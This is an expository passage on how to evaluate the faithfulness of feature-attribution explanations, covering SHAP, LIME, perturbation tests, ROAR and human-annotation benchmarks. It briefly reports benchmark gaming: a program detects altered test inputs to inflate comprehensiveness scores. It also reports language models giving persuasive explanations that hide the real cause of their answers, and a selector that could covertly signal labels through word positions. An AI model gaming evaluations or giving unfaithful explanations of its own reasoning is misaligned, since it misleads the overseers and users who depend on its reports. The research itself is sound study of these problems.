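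A sum of single-feature curves cannot represent an interaction, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. In the earlier example, f = x₁ · x₂, let each feature be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The predictor gives 0.75 instead of 1 at (1, 1), −0.25 instead of 0 at (0, 0), and 0.25 instead of 0 at the other two points, so its R² is 0.67. If the features take the values −1 and 1 instead, both curves are flat and R² is 0, even though the two features completely determine the output.

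Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves has the smallest mean squared error of any sum of single-feature curves. In that case, the average output at a debt of 0.3 is also the best prediction from that debt alone. The remaining error comes from interaction, which averages to zero at every value of each feature, so no adjustment to a curve can capture it. The 0.67 in the example is therefore the highest score that any sum of single-feature curves could reach for this model, and a low score does not by itself show that the explainer is poor.

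The experiments covered four types of model on 9 artificial and 13 real data sets. On all five artificial sets with independent features, SHAP scored below partial dependence, by 0.005 on average, as the theorem predicts. In the real data, on matters such as wine quality, spam and house prices, the features were related to one another, and SHAP scored higher. The table also includes accumulated local effects, a variant of partial dependence that avoids unrealistic cases by adding up the model's responses to small changes.

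| Method | R² with no fitted weights | R² with one fitted weight per feature |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

SHAP reproduced the model's outputs more closely than partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real data sets. Partial dependence handles correlated features poorly because it changes one feature and leaves the rest alone, which produces cases that never occur. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.85 between features, the curves for neural networks were so badly scaled that rescaling them with fitted weights raised R² by 59%, compared with only 4% for random forests. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but have not tested, that smooth models such as neural networks give more extreme outputs for unrealistic cases than forests do.

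LIME's low score is also partly due to scale, because its regression shrinks the slopes towards zero. Fitted weights undo much of this shrinkage.

As a control, Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each SHAP curve, and R² fell from 0.798 to −0.416, so the score depends on what the explanation contains. They also built curves from the model's raw outputs, without attributions, which reached an R² of 0.781 with fitted weights. SHAP's advantage over this baseline is only about 0.04, and LIME falls below it. The average for partial dependence is also somewhat inflated, because the study left out another data set on which the partial dependence predictor for one model did far worse than predicting the model's average output every time.

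### Predicting the model from the highlighted features

AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation), proposed by Rawal and colleagues, tests only whether the highlighted features are enough to predict the model's output, and ignores the sizes of the effects. For each case, it takes the n features with the largest attributions, positive or negative. It then finds the k cases in the data set that are most similar on those features alone, and predicts the model's output from the outputs for these neighbours. The score is the share of cases in which this prediction is right. One can also average the score over every n, so that it depends on the full order of the features.

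Rawal and colleagues illustrate AXE with four clusters of points, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that outputs 1 whenever the first feature is positive. For a point at (2, 2), if an explanation ranks the first feature highest, AXE selects neighbours from the two clusters on the right. The model outputs 1 for all of them, so the explanation scores close to 1. If an explanation ranks the second feature highest, AXE selects neighbours from the two upper clusters, where half the outputs are 0, and the explanation scores about 0.5. On a real diabetes prediction for which four explainers gave conflicting attributions, AXE scored SHAP at 1.0, integrated gradients at 0.8, LIME at 0.6 and plain gradients at 0.4.

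Because every neighbour is a real case, the score does not depend on a method for generating artificial copies. Like R², however, it can mislead when two features are correlated. Suppose that the lender refuses everyone who scores above 0.5, and that AXE uses one feature and many neighbours. Neighbours with the same postcode give the right decision for 83% of applicants, those with the same income band for 80%, and those with a similar debt for 67%. AXE therefore gives a better score to an explanation that ranks income band first than to one that ranks debt first, although the model uses debt and does not take income band as an input.

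Whether this is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. Rawal and colleagues want explanations that help people predict what a model will do. Income band helps with that, but not with telling an applicant how to change the decision. In the clusters example, the two features are unrelated, so the most predictive feature is also the one the model uses. In a harder test, AXE ranked the model's real deciding feature above a planted decoy every time.

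Testing whether the model uses postcode or income band requires applicants for whom the usual pairing of the two doesn't hold. If the data contain no such applicants, someone has to invent them, as Trepan does by drawing each feature's value separately. Rawal and colleagues reject this approach, arguing that an explanation's score for a real case should not change when the model's behaviour on unrealistic cases changes. Following this principle keeps AXE from being affected by strange outputs in regions where the model has no training data, but it also excludes the only evidence that could show which of two features the model uses when they always occur together.

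### Fidelity against simplicity

Fidelity is only informative alongside some limit on complexity, because a black box used as its own surrogate would match every output and explain nothing. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), which sorts the evaluation measures from 362 publications into 41 groups, treats fidelity and parsimony as separate requirements. Trepan limits the number of splits, and LIME limits the number of features, K.

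Limiting the size of an explanation reduces its fidelity much more in some cases than in others. On the protein-coding task, Trepan matched the network on 92.4% of cases with an average of 10 splits, whereas the tree trained directly on the data had 155 and was less accurate. Craven and Shavlik note that other networks may need very large trees. A SHAP explanation loses fidelity when someone shortens its list of features, as in the caffeine example.

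Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured how much more closely a more flexible surrogate reproduces a model's outputs. They explained a neural network's predictions on eight data sets using LIME's usual linear surrogate, a decision tree, and a neural decision tree. A neural decision tree replaces the yes-or-no tests of an ordinary tree with gradual ones and adjusts them all together. The table gives the local R² for four of the data sets.

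| Data set | Linear | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames house prices | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The neural decision tree had the highest fidelity on seven of the eight datasets, but the linear surrogate had the highest on Ames house prices and was much more faithful than the ordinary tree on diabetes. The form of the surrogate evidently has to suit the model, and more complexity doesn't always help. Flexibility can also make explanations less repeatable. On the digits, explanations from repeated runs had an average similarity of 0.98 for the linear surrogate and 0.82 for the neural tree.

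For image models, a simpler explanation usually means a smoother one. The gradient of an image classifier often looks like scattered noise, and many explainers reduce the noise by, in effect, explaining a smoother function than the model. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) measure how much fine detail an explanation contains, and call the difference between the original and the smoothed version the explanation gap. Much of the detail comes from the sharp corners in ReLU, a function that most image networks apply at every layer. Changing the model can therefore simplify the explanation too, since networks trained with a rounded version of ReLU had smoother gradients, which left less for an explainer to remove.

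Plots of pairs of features, which can show interactions, could replace single-feature curves, but the spam data set has 57 features and therefore 1,596 pairs. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their score ignores readability even for single curves, and that a method that spreads its information over forty features could score well but be useless in practice.

Selbæk and Hammer also compare the explanations with a simple additive model fitted directly to the outcomes. On the classification tasks, they measured the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The black boxes averaged 0.917, the predictor built from SHAP 0.895, and the additive model 0.900. Selbæk and Hammer take this as some support for keeping the black box and explaining it, against Rudin's advice to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. The same figures can also support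 Rudin, because the additive model scores 0.017 lower than the black boxes and its curves describe its own predictions exactly.

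## Do the highlighted features drive the model, and why do tests disagree?

Perturbation tests can catch mistakes like the one in Explanation B, which matches the loan scorer closely but highlights a feature the model never uses. Most of these tests track a score s, such as the probability of the class the model predicted for the original input x.

*Infidelity*, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, treats an attribution as a forecast of how the score will respond. Draw a change I at random, subtract it from the input, and compare the forecast drop in the score with the real one:

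infidelity = average over I of ( φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )².

Here φ · I multiplies each feature's attribution by the change in that feature and adds up the results. Lower is better.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a correlation instead. They pick random groups S of features, all of the same size, and set each group to reference values:

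faithfulness correlation = correlation over S of ( Σ φᵢ for i in S, s(x) − s(x with S replaced) ).

A correlation ignores scale, so an explanation whose attributions are all twice too large can still get a perfect 1.

Two further tests apply to rationales. They come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), whose *ERASER* benchmark collects seven text data sets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. For a rationale R,

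comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R),

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R).

If the model needs the rationale, removing it should lower the score a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. If the rationale is enough for the prediction, keeping only the rationale should barely lower the score, so low sufficiency is good, despite the name. We can also apply these tests to an attribution by treating its top few features as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues average the results over several rationale lengths, from the top 1% of the words to the top 50%.

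An applicant with a debt of 0.8, a postcode of 1 and an income band of 1 has a score of 0.88. If we remove a feature by setting it to 0, her score falls by 0.48 without the debt, by 0.40 without the postcode, and not at all without the income band. The coefficients in Explanation A predict exactly these drops, while those in Explanation B predict drops of 0.48 for the debt, 0 for the postcode and 0.40 for the income band.

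| Test (one feature at a time for the first two) | Better if | A: debt, postcode | B: debt, income band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | low | 0 | 0.107 |
| Faithfulness correlation | high | 1.00 | −0.21 |
| Comprehensiveness | high | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Sufficiency | low | 0 | 0.40 |

Explanation A does better every time, although the two explanations had similar fidelity scores. The difference appears because the tests query the model about an applicant with a low income band and a postcode of 0, a combination found in only 2.5% of real applications.

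### Opposite verdicts on the same rationale

The loan scorer simply adds up its features. Disagreements start when features interact. Suppose that a review classifier has the score

s = 0.8 × max(x₁, x₂) + 0.2 × x₃,

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1 if the review contains "superb", "wonderful" and "recommended", and 0 if it doesn't. Either word of praise is worth 0.8, and the other then adds nothing. A review with all three words scores 1.

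| Rationale | Score with only these words | Sufficiency (low is good) | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| recommended | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| superb, wonderful | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| superb, recommended | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

"Superb" scores much better on sufficiency than "recommended" as a one-word rationale, but it scores worse on comprehensiveness because removing it has little effect on the model's prediction while "wonderful" is still there. The two tests still disagree when the rationale can have two words, with "superb, recommended" scoring better on sufficiency and "superb, wonderful" on comprehensiveness.

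Infidelity can rank the same two attributions in opposite orders, depending on which words the test removes. If the test removes one word at a time, the drops are 0, 0 and 0.2, so an attribution of (0, 0, 0.2) gets a perfect score of 0, even though it gives no credit to either word of praise. The Shapley values, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), get 0.107. If the test instead removes the two words of praise together and "recommended" on its own, the Shapley values get 0 and the other attribution gets 0.32. Yeh and colleagues show that many well-known explanations are the best possible under infidelity for some choice of changes to the input. Rawal and colleagues found the same for local fidelity.

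Tests can disagree even when the model is ordinary. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four on-off features in which switching a feature on never lowers the score. They then give three attributions for the same prediction. One does best on infidelity, another on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness.

### Inputs the model has never seen

The calculations above assume that the model's response to an altered input shows how much the removed features mattered. But a photograph with black patches, or a sentence with half its words missing, is unlike anything in the training data. The model's score may fall because the input is strange, whichever pixels or words were removed. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025) found in *F-Fidelity* that plain removal tests sometimes gave random explanations better scores than explanations that matched the known answer.

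Strange inputs are also easy to recognise, so a developer can game the tests. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a program that detects whether a text has been altered for a test and adjusts the prediction accordingly. On a data set of questions about medical evidence, it raised the comprehensiveness of LIME's rationales from 0.16 to 0.66 without changing the classifier's F1 score of 58.2. With the same program, randomly chosen words scored 0.65. A high score is therefore weak evidence of fidelity if the developer knew which test would be used.

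The best-known remedy is to retrain the model on altered inputs, so that they are no longer unlike its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* and called it ROAR (RemOve And Retrain).

1. *Rank.* Run the explainer on every image and sort the pixels by importance.
2. *Remove.* Blank out the same share of top pixels, say 30%, in every training and test image.
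3. *Retrain.* Train a new model on the altered images, and repeat this five times to even out chance.
4. *Compare.* If accuracy falls a lot, the explainer had found pixels that carry information about the class.

On artificial data, accuracy stayed level while the researchers removed the first 75% of features, which were uninformative, and fell only once they began removing the informative ones. A drop in accuracy under ROAR therefore reflects lost information rather than the strangeness of the altered inputs. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret because, as Hooker and colleagues point out, if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone.

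ROAR's retraining is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know about one particular model. If ROAR removes postcode from every loan application and retrains, the new model can use income band instead, with little loss of accuracy. Postcode would then look dispensable, although the original model's scores depend on it. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that, because ROAR measures a series of new models, it mostly indicates how well an explainer finds the key features of the data set.

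Retraining can also leak the class through the position of the removed pixels. Rong and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of images in which the object appears on the left or the right depending on its class. If an explainer correctly marks the object and those pixels are blanked out, the retrained model can still predict the class from the position of the blank area. Accuracy stays high, so the explainer scores badly despite finding the right pixels. Rong and colleagues found that this leak was significant for popular explainers on real data and proposed ROAD as a successor to ROAR. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD are persistently biased towards blurry attributions.

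Zheng and colleagues try to avoid both unfamiliar inputs and leaked class information. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed share of each input. Because no explainer influences which parts are removed, the gaps reveal nothing about the class. During the test, they remove a random portion of the highlighted features, never exceeding the share of the input used in fine-tuning. For example, if an image has 1,000 patches and the limit is 10%, the test can remove at most 100 patches. If an explanation highlights 400 patches and the test is meant to remove half of them, it removes 100 instead of 200.

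To find out which test works best, Zheng and colleagues created explanations whose order of quality they knew. They added increasing amounts of random noise to a good explanation and checked whether each test ranked the six resulting versions correctly. In the table, 1 means the correct order and −1 means the exact reverse. SmoothGrad, used here in its squared version, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, and Grad-CAM marks broad regions. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are collections of small photographs.

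| Removal test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| Partial removal, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, plain removal and ROAR rank the noisiest explanations near the top. F-Fidelity has the best result or ties for it in every column, but partial removal, which needs no fine-tuning, matches it in three of the four. When the researchers kept the highlighted pixels and removed the rest, instead of the reverse, every test ranked the image explanations correctly.

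On text, plain removal was already almost perfect, and Zheng and colleagues recommend the simpler tests for models that cope well with missing words. Evaluators can check this beforehand by masking random parts of the input and measuring how far accuracy falls. F-Fidelity also has a drawback, since the fine-tuned copy isn't quite the model being explained. If fine-tuning makes the copy rely on a wider range of features, the test could give a low score to an accurate explanation of the original.

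### Models whose contributions are known

A researcher who builds the model doesn't need perturbations, because the model's formula shows what each feature contributed. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, generated 2,000 formulas, each a sum of terms involving one or a few features. They also trained additive models, and neural networks with the same additive structure, on real data. When a term combined two features, they compared its value with the sum of the explainer's attributions for both, because there is no single right way to divide the term's value between them.

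They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 when the explainer's list points in the same direction as the true one, 1 when the two are perpendicular, and 2 when they are opposite. On six models of house prices, reoffending and credit, SHAP's error was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 for a network trained on the reoffending data to 0.949 for an additive model of credit. On the artificial formulas, every explainer did worse as the number of features and interactions grew.

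LIME appeared to improve with more features, but only because it often failed to produce explanations for the harder formulas. It produced them for 39% of those formulas, compared with 91% for SHAP.

SHAP leads partly because of how Shapley values are defined. In a model that adds up separate terms, a feature's Shapley value is its own term minus that term's average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing. The test therefore checks whether SHAP's sampling reaches the answer its definition guarantees. LIME estimates a slope near one input. Even if that slope is exact, multiplying it by the feature's value need not give the contribution of a curved term.

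The study also compared errors in the contributions with errors in the output. An explanation that gave our loan applicant 0.38 for debt and nothing for postcode would add up to the right total but divide it wrongly between the two features. On the real data, the rank correlation between accuracy on the output and accuracy on the contributions was 1.00 for the network trained on reoffending, but only 0.20 for the additive model of credit.

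The Boston housing data include a column derived from the proportion of Black residents in each town, and a neural network had learned to use it. MAPLE, an explainer that combines a random forest with local linear models, missed the effect entirely, so a regulator who relied on it would have concluded that the network ignored race. LIME recovered little more than the effect's average size. LIME's typical error was three times the spread of the true contributions, while SHAP's was 0.13 times the spread.

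Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that a test like this can expose a bad explainer but can't prove that an explainer is faithful to every model. In a later version of the study, *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023), they argue that we shouldn't expect an explainer that fails here to do well on ordinary neural networks, which have more interactions. That inference seems sound for LIME, but it doesn't show that SHAP would do well on those networks, because the models with known contributions are the ones that suit SHAP best.

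### Which tests notice a damaged explanation?

Selbæk and Hammer evaluated the tests themselves by damaging the feature curves from their 13 real data sets by known amounts. In some versions, they added noise in proportion to each curve's height. In the most drastic version, they shuffled the values along each curve, so the effect shown for a debt of 0.1 might move to 0.8. A working test should score the intact explanation above the damaged one, which random guessing would do half the time.

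Besides infidelity and faithfulness correlation, they examined the R² of the predictor built from the explanation and three measures that don't compare the explanation with the model's response. *Max-sensitivity* is the largest change in the explanation when the input changes slightly, and lower is better. *Sparseness* and *complexity* both measure how much an explanation concentrates attribution on a few features.

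| Test | Light noise | Heavy noise | Shuffled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| R² of the induced predictor | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 96% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 36% | 29% |
| Complexity | 34% | 34% | 28% |

*Share of comparisons in which the intact explanation scored better. Light noise is half of each curve's own variation, and heavy noise is twice that variation.*

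Infidelity detected heavy noise but gave the shuffled explanation the better score in about two-thirds of cases. Selbæk and Hammer explain that shuffling doesn't change the sizes of the attributions, and that infidelity, with the small random changes they used, mostly measures size. A mismatch of units may add to the problem, because for small changes the formula needs slopes, as in the loan example, whereas SHAP values are contributions.

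Sparseness and complexity did worse than chance throughout. Noise tends to inflate the credit given to an arbitrary feature, which makes the explanation look more concentrated. Neither measure was meant to detect unfaithfulness, but when a benchmark reports sparseness beside faithfulness, readers may take a higher sparseness score to mean a better explanation.

The good result for max-sensitivity also calls for some caution, because an explainer that returned the same list for every input would get the best possible score, whatever the model did. Max-sensitivity detects noise because noise makes the curves jagged, but it would miss a smooth explanation that highlighted the wrong features. Selbæk and Hammer also admit that the experiment gives some advantage to tests computed from the curves. Their firmest conclusion is that a test isn't measuring faithfulness if it ranks shuffled values above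 intact ones.

A test's results can also depend heavily on the data. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) scored LIME, SHAP and a method that removes one feature at a time on 32 data sets. Explanation quality seemed to depend mainly on the complexity of the data and how the features were distributed, and didn't consistently follow model accuracy. An explainer that scores well on one data set may therefore not score well on another.

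### SHAP on the internal features of a language model

Researchers can also intervene inside a model. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method for SAE Features*, did this with GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activity of one layer as a list of features (32,768 in this case), few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as praise.

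The researchers trained a small classifier, or *probe*, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using these features. They then used SHAP to attribute the probe's output to the features. Finally, they raised one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how much this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. They did this for the 116 features that the probe used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences.

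For a linear probe, the size of a feature's SHAP value correlated at 0.26 with the size of its real effect. The correlation for direction, meaning whether the feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful", was −0.05, no better than chance. For a probe built from a small neural network, the correlations were 0.28 for size and −0.16 for direction. On that second probe, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another much more closely than SHAP agreed with the real effects, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, so a developer who took agreement among explainers as confirmation would have been misled.

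SHAP values are exact for a linear probe, so the low correlations don't show that SHAP misdescribed the probe. The researchers deliberately measured effects on GPT-2 itself, which may predict the next word without the features that the probe uses. A faithful explanation of the probe can therefore be a poor guide to GPT-2, much as an exact account of Explanation B's surrogate would be a poor guide to the loan scorer.

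The direction result also has a simpler cause. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's SHAP value over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, this average is its weight on the feature times the difference between the feature's mean activity in those sentences and in a reference sample. Both sets of sentences come from the same collection, so the difference is small and its sign is probably close to random. The weights alone correlated at 0.41 with the direction of the effects.

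SHAP values for single sentences predicted the direction of a feature's effect better than the averages did, but still not reliably. For the linear probe, among the features active in a sentence, the correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.14 for the single-sentence values and −0.31 for the averages. The averages predicted the size of the effect at least as well as the single-sentence values.

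Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment, SHAP ranked a feature whose activity had changed above one whose activity hadn't in 79% of comparisons. When they deleted the one emotional word, it did so in 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, each too slight to detect. These results come from one layer of one small model on one task, and some of the correlations disappeared with smaller samples of features.

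### Different claims or unreliable tests?

One response to the disagreement is to distrust the tests. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover found in 2025 that several fidelity metrics gave wrong scores even on transparent models, and concluded that some "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". On this view, the tests are all meant to measure the same thing, so the differences between them are errors and better tests would eventually agree.

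Shanklin and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to a different cause. They describe eight tests in a common form that specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, which responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the responses into one number. In this form, the tests fall into three groups according to the claim they check.

| Claim | Tests | What would make the claim false |
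|---|---|---|
| The numbers forecast or track changes in the score | infidelity, faithfulness correlation | the score changes by different amounts or in a different pattern |
| The prediction depends on these features | comprehensiveness | the score survives without them |
| These features are enough for the prediction | sufficiency | the score falls when only they remain |

The same explanation can be read as making different claims about a model. The one-word rationale "superb" could mean that the word was enough for a positive verdict, which is nearly true of the review classifier, or that the verdict depended on the word, which is false. Similarly, a reader can take an attribution as a forecast, a ranking, or a way to pick the top few features. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier called the faithfulness requirement vague and incomplete, and proposed to complete it with the causal story that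 people read into an explanation. Shanklin and colleagues think the right way to complete it depends on how the explanation is used, and work through the case of credit-denial notices.

They argue against the error view by pointing out that each test still ranks explanations exactly as it did before being put into the common form. The tests therefore differ in what they measure, not just in how accurately they measure it. The review classifier supports this, because its scores of 0.2 and 0.8 are exact and involve no sampling, so better measurement could not make sufficiency and comprehensiveness agree about "superb". They would still disagree even if every combination of the three words were common in real reviews.

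But this account can't explain every failure. Plain removal rewarded the noisiest Grad-CAM maps, though no alternative claim justified the reward, and a shuffled curve isn't a better forecast of anything. The tests in those experiments failed at their own task. Shanklin and colleagues accept that strange inputs and other procedural flaws can distort a result, and they leave ROAR out of their scheme because it changes the model as well as the input. They argue that a reliable test may still check the wrong claim. A developer who has chosen the right claim also needs to check that the test is reliable, by trying it on explanations with known damage.

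The value that replaces a removed feature can change which question a test answers, or it can introduce error. For the loan applicant's postcode, 0 and the average of 0.5 are both sensible replacements, but they answer different questions, as two reference inputs for a Shapley value do. People seldom want to know how a model's output would change if part of a photograph were a black square, so that replacement is more likely to introduce error.

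## Who decides whether a highlighted feature is trustworthy?

Explanation A gets a perfect infidelity score even though it lists postcode, because perturbation tests check only whether an explanation accurately describes the model. People usually set the standard for whether the model should rely on a feature.

The simplest standard is a list of features that a model should or shouldn't use, such as a regulator's list of prohibited grounds for refusing credit. This takes little work because one list covers every input, but it doesn't account for context. For example, the word "unpredictable" is positive when it describes a thriller's plot but negative when it describes a car's brakes. Annotators can allow for context by marking the relevant words or image regions in each input before they see any explanation. Experts can also review finished explanations. They can accept a good reason that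 nobody anticipated, but may also accept a bad one that is well presented.

The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes agreement with annotators' highlights as a common stand-in for *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Agreement and plausibility can differ because a reader may be convinced by a word that no annotator would have picked.

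### Scoring the overlap

In the e-SNLI data set, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One contradictory pair is "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and "There are ten children playing". Annotators marked "Five" and "ten" as the reason for the contradiction. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked language models to name the important words in the same pair.

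If E is the set of words in the explanation and H is the set that people marked, *intersection over union* is

IoU = (number of words in both E and H) / (number of words in E or H or both).

*Token F1* measures how closely the tokens in an explanation (E) match the tokens people marked (H), where a token is a word or part of a word. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of E that people marked, and recall, the share of H that the explanation includes.

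| Model | Words named | IoU | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Five children, ten children | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | children, ten | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | children, playing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a single input, F1 and IoU always rank explanations in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). But *ERASER* applies IoU to one phrase at a time and counts a phrase as a match only if its IoU with a marked phrase is above 0.5. "Five children" has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with "Five", so Mistral's answer contains no matches under this rule. On film reviews, one model in the benchmark had a token F1 of 0.322 but a phrase-based F1 of only 0.012.

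An attribution scores every word, so counting overlaps requires a cut-off. *ERASER* avoids choosing one by plotting precision against recall at every cut-off and taking the area under the curve (AUPRC). For images, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* mainly uses *importance mass*, the share of the attribution that falls inside the object's outline.

Overlap scores are hard to interpret without knowing how random choices and individual people score. Fayyaz and colleagues picked as many random words as people had marked and got an F1 of 0.27 on e-SNLI and 0.34 on FEVER, a fact-checking data set. When told how many words to name, Llama-2 scored 0.21 on FEVER, which is worse than chance, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.43. In *ERASER*, individual annotators had an average F1 of 0.80 against the majority's marks on e-SNLI and 0.62 on a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. An explainer that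 scored 0.6 on those questions would agree with the majority about as well as a person does.

### Whose marks, and of what?

In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven data sets, doctors marked the passages in reports of clinical trials, and paid online workers marked some of the other texts. The benchmark's creators expected the doctors to agree with one another but didn't collect the duplicate markings needed to check this.

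These people marked reasons for the correct answer. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) reports that the instructions for one of the data sets told workers to highlight the words in a question that justify the true answer. When a model answers wrongly, there are no human highlights to compare with its real reasons. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore used explanations of the correct answer when they compared each model with people, and explanations of the model's own answer when they tested faithfulness. For every wrong prediction, the two scores apply to different explanations.

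Annotators can still disagree after training. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used news sentences in which trained annotators had highlighted the biased words. Five annotators had voted on whether each sentence was biased at all, and their agreement was only 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some researchers now use language models as annotators. *Learning to Explain* (2026) first compared machine-made highlights with human ones on HateXplain, a collection of hateful posts. It then used a language model, guided by 30 human-labelled examples, to annotate about 6,000 sentences from film reviews, and kept only the sentences that the model classified correctly. Scoring an explainer against such highlights measures its agreement with another model's annotations, which reflect human judgment only indirectly.

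### The case against human judges

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement. People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check wouldn't need the explanation. Correct answers supplied by people don't help either, because they reflect beliefs about what the model ought to do, and an explainer should account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

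They also deny that helping users is evidence of faithfulness. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, reject the others, and make better decisions, even though every highlight misdescribed the model.

A convincing error in an explanation may be worse than an obvious one. Suppose the model that gave the judge a reoffending score relied on the defendant's neighbourhood. If the explanation highlighted his shoe size, the judge would probably disregard the score or ask what had gone wrong. If it highlighted his previous convictions, she would have no reason to look further, and the defendant could not contest the use of his neighbourhood because nobody would know about it.

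Language models can easily produce convincing reasons. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, describe a model deciding whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence. The model chose option B, "plausible", and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the options were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders like Silva don't usually take throws. Each explanation is persuasive on its own, but neither mentions the answer's position, which seems to have determined the choice. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people similarly gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly changed.

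### Two replies

One reply is that prior knowledge lets people recognise a bad model. The students in the husky experiment lost trust in the classifier because they knew that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) accept that a user may trust a model more or less depending on whether the highlights match her expectations.

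The wolf experiment is a good reason to compare a faithful explanation with human expectations, but it doesn't support ranking explainers by how well they match those expectations. The students learned something because LIME highlighted the snow, which no annotator would have marked as part of a wolf. An explainer that highlighted the animal's face would have overlapped more with human annotations and left the students trusting the classifier.

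The other reply is that people can't use an explanation they don't understand, however faithful it is. Some text models consist of a selector, which picks out words, and a predictor, which sees only those words. *ERASER* treats the selected words as faithful by construction and scores them only on agreement with annotators. In their later paper, Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the selector could make the decision itself and signal it to the predictor through its choice of words, for example by selecting words near the beginning of a positive review and near the end of a negative one. The predictor would need only the position of the words, while a reader would assume that their meaning mattered.

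Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the positions of the selected words could reveal the label by training a separate classifier on those positions, without the words themselves. On film reviews, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, the classifier reached 69% for one selector-predictor model and 54% for another. On news stories with four possible topics, it reached 41% for the first model, compared with 25% for guessing. These results show that the positions contained information about the label, but don't prove that the predictors used it. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want a highlight to mean what its readers take it to mean.

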